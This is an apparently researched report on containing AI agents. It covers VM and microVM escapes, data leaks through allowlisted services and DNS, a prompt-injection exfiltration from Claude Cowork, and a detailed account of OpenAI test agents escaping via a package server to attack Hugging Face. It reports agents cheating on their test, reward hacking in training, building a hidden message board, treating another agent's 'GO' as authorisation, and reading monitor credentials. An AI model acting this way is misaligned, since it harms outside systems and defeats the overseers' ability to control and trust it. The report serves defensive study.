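Trail of Bits concludes that nobody can now assume "a mere VM" will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. It recommends treating such agents like the well-funded hacking groups that spend months inside a target's network. Schneier (2026) writes in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, "It won't work." The argument is about how much code an attacker can reach, since even giving the virtual machine a display adds software on the host that may contain an exploitable flaw.

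The newsletter tl;dr sec draws a more hopeful lesson about small virtual machines and fast updates. Trail of Bits also recommends stripped-down software such as Firecracker and a Linux distribution that adopts fixes quickly, but the two disagree about how much protection these measures give. The hopeful view is that an attacker has to find several new flaws in a small body of code before someone else finds and fixes them, while the pessimistic view is that capable models will find them anyway.

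The three attempts can support both readings. The agent used one flaw in the first, two in the second and four in the third. Each round of updates therefore made the job harder, but the updates only delayed the agent by hours.

New flaws have also become cheap to find. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated system that found and confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. All of them allow someone with limited access to a computer to gain more. An attacker who uses one inside a microVM gains control only of the guest and still needs another flaw in KVM or Firecracker. Those are probably rarer and more expensive to find, but OpenAI's figure suggests that a second kernel adds less protection than it did when an expert needed weeks to find each flaw.

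Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws, but a patch protects only the hosts that install it. The second escape used a flaw that the library's developers had already fixed. Trail of Bits writes that "a distribution with rapid updates is now a requirement."

The test also qualifies Anthropic's advice to trust well-tested components over custom ones. Anthropic has found its hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines) and gVisor dependable, and traces its failures to software it built around them. SharedRoot fits that pattern, since the weak point was how Cowork shared the disk. But QEMU and KVM, which are as widely used as any software of their kind, still contained flaws that nobody had reported. Cowork runs on Apple's and Microsoft's virtualization software, which Trail of Bits did not test.

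For an ordinary coding or office agent, a small and promptly updated virtual machine is still a large improvement on a container. For a model with strong hacking skills and weak safeguards, the evidence favours Trail of Bits, and the operator needs a way to detect an attack in progress. Dinaburg restarted the host after the first crash to continue the test. An operator who treated that crash as an attack would have stopped the agent after about an hour, before it had read anything on the host. Other precautions from Trail of Bits, listed by CyberInsider, include short runs, a fresh environment for each run and active monitoring.

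Virtual machines also leave some risks even when their isolation holds. In the invoice job, an agent in a virtual machine with an open internet connection could still send every invoice to a stranger. Geiger (2026), in *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*, compares Red Hat's sandboxed containers with NVIDIA's OpenShell. Red Hat's product isolates kernel attacks but does not filter network traffic, while OpenShell catches attempts to send data out but cannot stop a kernel attack. Geiger, who writes for Red Hat, recommends using both.

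## Data leaks through permitted network connections

In 2025 and 2026, researchers got data out of several well-isolated sandboxes through network connections that the vendor had deliberately permitted or had left open. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, writes that isolation without egress control "contains the process, not its consequences". Cutting off the network would stop code from sending data out, but most agents need the network to install packages, call a service or deliver a result.

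### What a network limit can read

Suppose the invoice program's `invoice_reader` package uploads the seventeenth invoice to a text-recognition service at `ocr.example.com`. The program first looks up that name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. It then connects to the address and states the name again, normally unencrypted, so that a server hosting many sites can pick the right one. After that, TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, hides the request itself:

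```text
POST /v1/scan
Host: ocr.example.com
Authorization: Bearer <access key>

<scanned page of invoice 17>
```

Network limits differ in how much of this exchange they can read:

| Limit | What it can read of the upload | Effect on the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Everything works, including an upload to a stranger |
| Full block | Only that the program tried to connect | The program must read the scans with software already in the sandbox |
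| Allowlist by hostname | The name `ocr.example.com` and the numerical address | The service works once someone adds its name to the list |
| Decrypting proxy | The whole request, including the access key and the page | The service works, but programs in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate, and some refuse |

Vercel Sandbox, a commercial service that runs agents' code in microVMs, supports all four. Network access is unrestricted by default, according to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, a documentation page from February 2026. The firewall runs on the host, so code in the microVM cannot switch it off, even as root. For an ordinary permitted site, it checks the name and address, then forwards the traffic without decrypting it. It decrypts traffic only for sites where the operator has set more detailed rules, such as allowing one kind of request to one path.

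A hostname is weak evidence of where data is going, because the program supplies it. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox may be able to use domain fronting, which means naming a permitted site in the unencrypted part of a connection and requesting a different one in the encrypted part. Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt traffic by default, so it cannot compare the two names. Users who need that check can supply their own decrypting proxy.

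Anthropic also warns that allowing access to broad domains such as github.com can let data leak. Anyone can open an account there, so a program allowed to download the firm's code may also be able to upload the firm's invoices to someone else's project.

Strict network limits cause the most trouble when code needs to install packages, which usually come from a public server called a registry. Vercel suggests changing the limits as the job proceeds. The sandbox has open network access during setup and none while untrusted code runs. After the user approves, it gets a brief connection to deliver the results. Packages can run code as they install, so the invoices should enter the sandbox only after the open access ends. If the agent discovers halfway through the job that it needs a PDF converter, it has to wait for someone to reopen the connection.

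Leaving a package server on the allowlist avoids that wait, but the server then becomes part of the sandbox's boundary. GitLab (2026) reports that an OpenAI model escaped a test environment in July through a flaw in an allowlisted package proxy.

### The right address and the wrong account

The network allowlist for Claude Cowork's virtual machine includes Anthropic's API, because Cowork cannot work without it. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which demonstrated a data leak through that connection.

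In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property files and a document presented as a guide for Claude on how to analyse them. Hidden text in the document contained instructions to upload a file to Anthropic's file-storage service, along with an access key for the attacker's account. Claude uploaded the file without asking the user. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its allowlist. The attacker could then open the user's file, which included financial figures and partial social security numbers.

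PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a small model, but it also got the stronger Opus 4.5 to leak customer records the same way. Rehberger had reported the weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

This was a bypass, since the virtual machine contained the code and the proxy followed its rules. The fault was in the rules themselves. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but by allowing its own API, it had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function that the domain offers.

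Anthropic's fix restricts connections by account as well as by address. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic could not run this check on its servers, because Cowork's requests look the same there as those from any other program that uses the API.

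Because Cowork's proxy runs inside the virtual machine, code that becomes root there might be able to interfere with it. SharedRoot, the attack on Cowork's shared disk, relied on a flaw that let Claude's commands become root. Vercel's firewall runs on the host, so code that becomes root inside a microVM still cannot touch it.

AgentCore Code Interpreter, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that runs code for agents, has a similar gap. Its Sandbox mode blocks the public internet but allows access to S3, the AWS file-storage service, so that programs can load data. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* found that programs could also read and write S3 storage belonging to other organisations. An attacker could use such storage to collect stolen files and send instructions to the program.

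Sonrai Security doesn't call this a vulnerability, because the feature works as AWS intended and AWS cannot know which storage each customer needs. Customers can limit the code to named storage areas, but only in VPC mode, which connects the code to a private network that the customer configures.

### An approved server that contacted another

In the Cowork and S3 cases, the attacker had an account at the permitted service. In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported a leak from Vercel Sandbox in which an approved server itself contacted the attacker's server.

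The allowlist rested on the assumption that data sent to an approved server would go no further. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes how AIR's researchers broke that assumption using a digital certificate, a file that computers use to prove their identity on encrypted connections. They designed a certificate that code in the sandbox could send to an approved server. When that server handled the certificate, it sent a request containing the data to a server the researchers controlled. The sandbox never contacted the researchers' server, so the firewall had no forbidden connection to block.

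According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time because it was not yet clear how to patch the flaw. Vercel had no fix when AIR published, and it did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out, since the flaw appeared to be longstanding.

This leak is hard to fix because someone else's server opens the forbidden connection. A decrypting proxy might help if the certificate is sent during the handshake, because the proxy makes its own connection to the server and doesn't have to forward the certificate. The operator would then have to decrypt traffic to every permitted site, including traffic that Vercel's firewall does not currently decrypt.

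The leak is a failure of the sandbox by Vercel's own standard. In August 2026, Vercel offered rewards of up to $50,000 for breaking the sandbox's boundaries, and its rules covered sending data past the firewall even if the code did not escape the microVM. That programme was due to close on 1 September, six weeks before AIR's report. Tuttle also warned in August that an approved service, such as a package service, could act as a relay.

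### Data hidden in name lookups

A sandbox can block every web connection and still leak data through DNS. A program can hide data in the domain name it looks up. DNS servers can pass the lookup along until it reaches a server controlled by the domain's owner, who then sees the full name. The reply can carry instructions back to the program. Each lookup holds little data, but a password or a summary of a medical report is short enough to send this way.

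AWS originally advertised AgentCore's Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". In September 2025, the security company BeyondTrust (2026) reported that the mode still allowed public DNS lookups, which could leak data. AWS reproduced the leak within days. It deployed a fix on 1 November, but had withdrawn it by 17 November and decided in December to change the documentation instead. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, also reported the leak in November.

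AWS said publicly that its services were operating as expected and that programs needed name lookups to use S3, but it had given the flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. AgentCore runs code in Firecracker microVMs, and the attack did not require breaking out of them. The damage depended on what the code was allowed to read. BeyondTrust found that the default permissions in AWS's starter kit covered every S3 bucket and every stored secret in the customer's account.

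AWS closed the leak in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings. Sonrai Security confirmed that Sandbox mode now resolves only the domain names that S3 needs. AWS's *Resource management* documentation now describes the mode as offering limited network access to AWS services.

AWS had recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation, but Gębala's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* reported that on 26 April it still leaked through DNS unless the customer had added a DNS firewall. AWS's *Network architecture*, which documents a sample design, warns that a program can get past a DNS firewall by connecting directly to a numerical address, which requires no lookup. Customers therefore need to limit connections as well as lookups.

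ChatGPT's code environment had the same weakness. It blocked direct connections to the internet, but Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found that name lookups still worked. A malicious prompt that a user copied from a website could cause data from the rest of the conversation to leak, as could malicious instructions in a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that other people can use.

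Check Point Research demonstrated this with a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. After a user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment, while ChatGPT told the user that it had not sent the data anywhere. ChatGPT normally asks for approval before a GPT sends data to an outside service. No approval prompt appeared here because the model assumed that its code environment could not send data out.

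OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already found the underlying problem, and the company finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the leak maliciously.

A later release can also undo a fix. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox* describes how Claude's code sandbox performed DNS lookups before its proxy could apply the network limits. Zenity Labs reported the leak to Anthropic on 28 November 2025 and confirmed on 12 December that it was closed. By May 2026, a newer deployment had reopened it, which Anthropic already knew from another researcher's report. An automated test that tries a forbidden lookup after every release could catch this kind of regression.

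Vendors can prevent most of these leaks without losing much usefulness. Vercel's firewall applies the same list of domains to DNS lookups as to connections. If all permitted traffic goes through a proxy, the proxy can look up names itself, so code in the sandbox doesn't need DNS access.

### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

Users of Anthropic's Claude Code can hide environment variables and credential files from sandboxed commands. This works well for keys that the job doesn't need.

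When a job needs a key, Vercel's firewall acts as the kind of proxy Anthropic recommends. It decrypts the request, adds the key and encrypts the request again. The operator can restrict the key to one operation, so that a program can submit results to a service but not read from it. Cloudflare (2026) offers a similar feature and can use a different key for each sandbox, which makes it easier to cut off one sandbox without disturbing the others.

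Under this arrangement, the sandbox's security also depends on the software that attaches the key. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) describes a failure of this software in Docker Sandboxes, a tool for running coding agents. When a developer approved an agent kit, Docker recorded the domains that could receive the developer's key, but it did not check the destinations again on later runs. A malicious update to a third-party kit could therefore redirect requests to an attacker's server, and Docker would send the key there without prompting the developer.

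Another bypass, CVE-2026-136998, affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* notes that the attacker received the developer's real key. The flaw appeared in version 0.43.0, and Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. Developers should also review earlier approvals and replace any key that may have leaked.

### Combining the remedies

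Each remedy covers a different route out of the sandbox:

| Remedy | What it would stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep secrets out of the sandbox | Theft of passwords and keys | Theft of the files the agent is working on |
| Attach keys outside | Theft of keys that the job needs | Misuse of the service while the job runs, and flaws in the software that attaches the keys |
| Bind permissions to an account | The Cowork upload, and transfers to other organisations' S3 storage | Leaks through the approved account, or through a server that contacts others |
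| Control name lookups | The DNS leaks from AgentCore, ChatGPT and Claude | Leaks through any permitted connection |

The first two remedies are the most dependable for protecting keys, because they still help when a network limit fails. But the Cowork and ChatGPT attacks took documents that the user had given the agent to work on. No operator can keep those documents out of the sandbox, so protecting them requires the other two remedies.

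For the invoice job, a combined set of rules might look like this:

```text
Name lookups:  ocr.example.com only
Connections:   ocr.example.com only
Requests:      POST to /v1/scan only
Access key:    the firm's key, added outside the sandbox;
               reject any request that already carries a key
All else:      deny
```

With the second rule alone, hidden text in an invoice could still make the agent send pages to an attacker's account at the same text-recognition service. The fourth rule prevents this, but it requires a proxy that decrypts the request, because the key can't be read while the request is encrypted. The first rule stops the program from hiding data in lookups for other domains.

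Under these rules, the firm still has to trust the text-recognition service with every page it receives, and the rules would not reliably stop a leak like the one AIR found. The firm also can't count on spotting a leak in its logs afterwards. Anthropic points out that when an injected instruction makes an agent leak data through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. In the Docker case, the logs didn't even record that Docker had attached a key. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, although this adds delay and will miss some attacks.

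## The OpenAI evaluation sandbox and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of an environment with no direct internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which develops smolagents and hosts AI models and datasets. They got out through a package server that OpenAI had provided so that they could install software. The agents were looking for answers to their test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's August technical report calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an unauthorised attack.

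### The environment before July

OpenAI ran each training or evaluation job in its own container, where an agent could typically use a shell, run Python and install packages. It controlled the network separately, with rules that varied from job to job:

```text
AGENT'S CODE
(one container per run)
   |
   +--> internet                    blocked
   |
   +--> package server  --------->  internet, for packages
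   |    (many runs, shared login)
   |
   +--> web cache       --------->  internet, under central rules
        (some runs only)
```

Each choice had a sensible purpose. Separate containers keep one agent's work away from another's, and blocking internet access stops agents from attacking outsiders or looking up answers. An internal server can supply the software agents need without letting every container contact public registries, and it makes installation more reliable. OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory for this. The web cache was for jobs that needed online material. A shared login was simpler than a separate one for every short-lived container, and a login for downloading packages probably did not seem very sensitive.

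However, the package server stood outside all the containers and kept whatever agents stored on it. Suppose an accounting firm runs each client's invoice job in a separate container, and every container uses the same login to install `invoice_reader` from one server. If that login can also store files, code in one client's run can leave bank details where another client's run will find them, even though the containers are working correctly.

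The server also had its own internet connection. The ban on internet access therefore depended on the server fetching packages and nothing else.

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to this kind of server was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI later removed the server from the environment, which gives that criticism some support. An operator who knows which packages a test needs can install them before the agent starts. This is harder in training, where agents work on many different tasks.

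### Signs from April to July

According to OpenAI's records, an agent wrote a file to the package server as early as 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became a message board. The agents could do this with the shared login alone, without exploiting any software flaw.

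By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them use the server's internet connection. On the same day, agents in an unrelated job sent requests through the web cache, using login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They created a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for further web requests. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July intrusion, but it shows that agents could use the cache to send data out, not only to fetch web pages.

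An internal team noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access around this time. The leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

On 26 June, agents used another flaw to turn the shared login into administrator access to the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the internal network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights that the on-call staff then decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

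The agents kept their administrator access for another week, until their heavy use crashed the server late on 4 July. Over the next two days, OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access and restricted the requests agents could make. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, an agent reached the internet again.

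OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, much as Hugging Face did after each reported escape from the smolagents interpreter. But agents could still contact the server, which could still contact the internet, so one more flaw was enough to give agents internet access again. The rebuild had also erased the message board, but the research model behind most of the later activity had been in training while the board and the internet access existed. Its agents started a new board on 8 July.

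### The intrusion

On 9 July, two agents separately became root on the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt even though the sandbox had failed, but the agent then got around them through the package server.

The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Starting on 11 July, agents used the credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run commands on its production systems. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one component to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They ran code on 41 production dataset workers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

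Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The daily totals in Hugging Face's account add up to 17,613 recorded actions, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

The agents also used a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left accessible without a login. They took control of the customer's container and launched some of their activity from it. Modal confirmed that its own isolation had held.

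Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible. It found out because agents were still attacking its internal systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. While responders investigated, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours after the alert. It linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and announced this the following day. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

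Several boundaries failed over these weeks:

| Date | What failed | Condition | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | The ban on internet access, through a bypass | A flaw in the package server, which had its own connection | None before the July rebuild |
| 26 June | The package server's administrator controls | A flaw, combined with the shared login | OpenAI removed the login from new jobs and blocked the vulnerable route |
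| 8 July | The ban on internet access, through a bypass | The rebuilt server could still make outside requests for agents | OpenAI cut sandboxes off from the server, then removed it |
| 9 July | The sandbox around the agents' code | Agents became root on the virtual machine beneath it | OpenAI required microVMs for all jobs in this environment |
| 13 July | The package server's administrator controls | A previously unknown flaw in how it processed packages | OpenAI blocked the route on 20 July |
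| 19 July | The container around the package server | A published kernel flaw still present on the machine | OpenAI wiped the affected machines and rebuilt the cluster |

The last of these was a sandbox escape of the kind that SandboxEscapeBench measures, but the container held the package server rather than the agents' code. An operator who hardens only the agent's container can overlook an escape from the package server's container.

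Also on 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. Trail of Bits' advice to use a fresh environment for each run would not have prevented this, because the server remained in place after the runs ended.

### Why the agents kept going

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret answer. It has 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, about 22%, and some may be impossible. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Dividing each group's share of the discussed tasks by the group's size gives

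(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board the more they reasoned. Agents tend to reason longest about tasks they cannot finish, so the effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate. Either way, a capable agent searches its surroundings for longer when a test gives it no acceptable way to give up.

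Training had also rewarded this behaviour. OpenAI built the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. In one of the training runs that produced it, attempts to probe the environment for shortcuts became more common, and some earned rewards. One agent in training had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score.

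By the time of the intrusion, most agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. After reading the test's published paper and code, they believed the grader would also check how they had found the answers. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include the check, so the attacks did not improve their scores.

Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Peters-Gill and colleagues had found a similar weakness in linked CaMeL agents. Other agents on the message board refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

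OpenAI is now training models to report broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop safely, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This could reduce the number of attempts, but an environment for testing unfinished models still has to contain models that have not learned these behaviours.

### Safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the evaluation without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. The agents also ran without the products' system prompts or the auto-review system that checks Codex's actions.

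These omissions made a large difference. In later experiments on the same test, OpenAI found that agents could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with a production system prompt and surrounding software. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run that OpenAI tested. These were preliminary experiments by the company that sells the products, and they provide little evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against an attacker deliberately trying to get past them.

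Some safeguards would interfere with the evaluation, such as a classifier that refuses hacking tasks and so hides a model's ability to do them. Monitoring can avoid this problem because it can raise an alarm without changing what the model attempts. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate with hindsight, having improved its detection of these behaviours while investigating the incident.

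An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. A tool correctly raised an alarm on 27 June, but the evaluation continued.

### Rebuilding the environment

As an immediate response on 20 July, OpenAI blocked the evaluation, denied outgoing connections and required microVMs. Its longer-term design is based on the assumption that any single component may fail.

High-risk code must now run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two layers of controls limit network access, one at the sandbox and one across the whole cluster. The second layer helps most if nothing that defeats the first can also defeat it. If an agent has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each layer and the layers fail independently, its chance of getting past both is one in a hundred. But if both layers allow traffic to the same package server, a single flaw in that server can defeat both.

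For this reason, securing the supporting services may be the most important repair. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing every service that high-risk code can still reach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company has also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, meaning access that an account holds even when it isn't using it. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

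For the most serious alerts, staff must now also pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If responders had applied that rule to the 12:03 alert on 19 July, they would have paused the agents by about 12:33, before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43 and gained root access on the cluster machine at 15:59.

To make these repairs, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it held back its largest planned run. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models.

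### A second lapse in September

The new environment failed on 20 September, when an agent training on a search task used a misconfigured name-lookup system to send questions to an outside chatbot. Researchers had already found the same kind of gap in AgentCore, ChatGPT and Claude's code sandbox.

Monitoring worked much better this time. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route at two independent layers.

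OpenAI also changed what the agents could connect to. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, explains that models in training now use a stored copy of the web. Agents can still learn to search and read pages, but they cannot use the copy to create accounts or upload files because, unlike the old web cache, it does not need to pass requests on to real sites.

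To stop runs faster, OpenAI built a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the control system fails. It works on the machines that run the model, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function. The delay occurs because those machines briefly store each job's permission to run. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

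The 35 seconds start after a person or an automatic rule has decided to stop the job. A faster switch would have shortened the September lapse but made no difference on 27 June, when staff chose to let the evaluation run. OpenAI now stops a research job automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, so staff no longer make that choice in the clearest cases.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, brings these measures together. According to 日本時事新聞, research models now work behind three barriers: a sandbox with few permissions, a virtual machine, and a network boundary that cuts off the entire cluster. Groups of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get past these barriers, with some success. Their findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing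 our frontier model training environment*. Agents had also done the last two in July, but this time OpenAI was looking for such weaknesses.

The strictest isolation applies only during research. Once a model passes a review, OpenAI's staff can use it for ordinary work, where it may have access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. The company then relies more on the model's behaviour, classifiers and monitoring, and it generally requires employees who use Codex to turn on auto-review.

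### Tests with the internet switched on

In other 2026 incidents, agents reached real systems without breaking any network limit. OpenAI (2026) describes a test that AISI, the UK institute behind SandboxEscapeBench, began on 25 July. Agents had to break into a simulated network, and AISI gave them live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI also switched off the classifiers that block hacking requests. It told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but did not specify what they could do on the internet.

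AISI found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of these, the model registered accounts with outside services and used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

In the other case, GPT-5.6 Sol made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet. The server held attack code meant for software in the simulated network. The setup did not work, and the server went offline when the test ended. AISI considered both actions unsanctioned because they involved real outside services and the task did not require them. It thinks the lack of guidance on internet use may have contributed. The other 17 events involved models from another lab.

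A test can also have internet access by mistake. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, told agents that they were offline when a configuration error had left them connected. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Related incidents occurred in Irregular's environment with other labs' models, and Irregular paused the evaluations.

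After these incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards in outside tests, and how it agrees on a test's scope, monitoring and conditions for stopping. It also planned to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other AI labs to work on shared practices.

An automated check could easily have caught the Irregular error by trying to contact an outside address before each test and blocking the test if the connection succeeded. AISI's problem is harder to solve, because evaluators cannot see what an agent would do with the tools and services available to a real attacker unless they give it live access.
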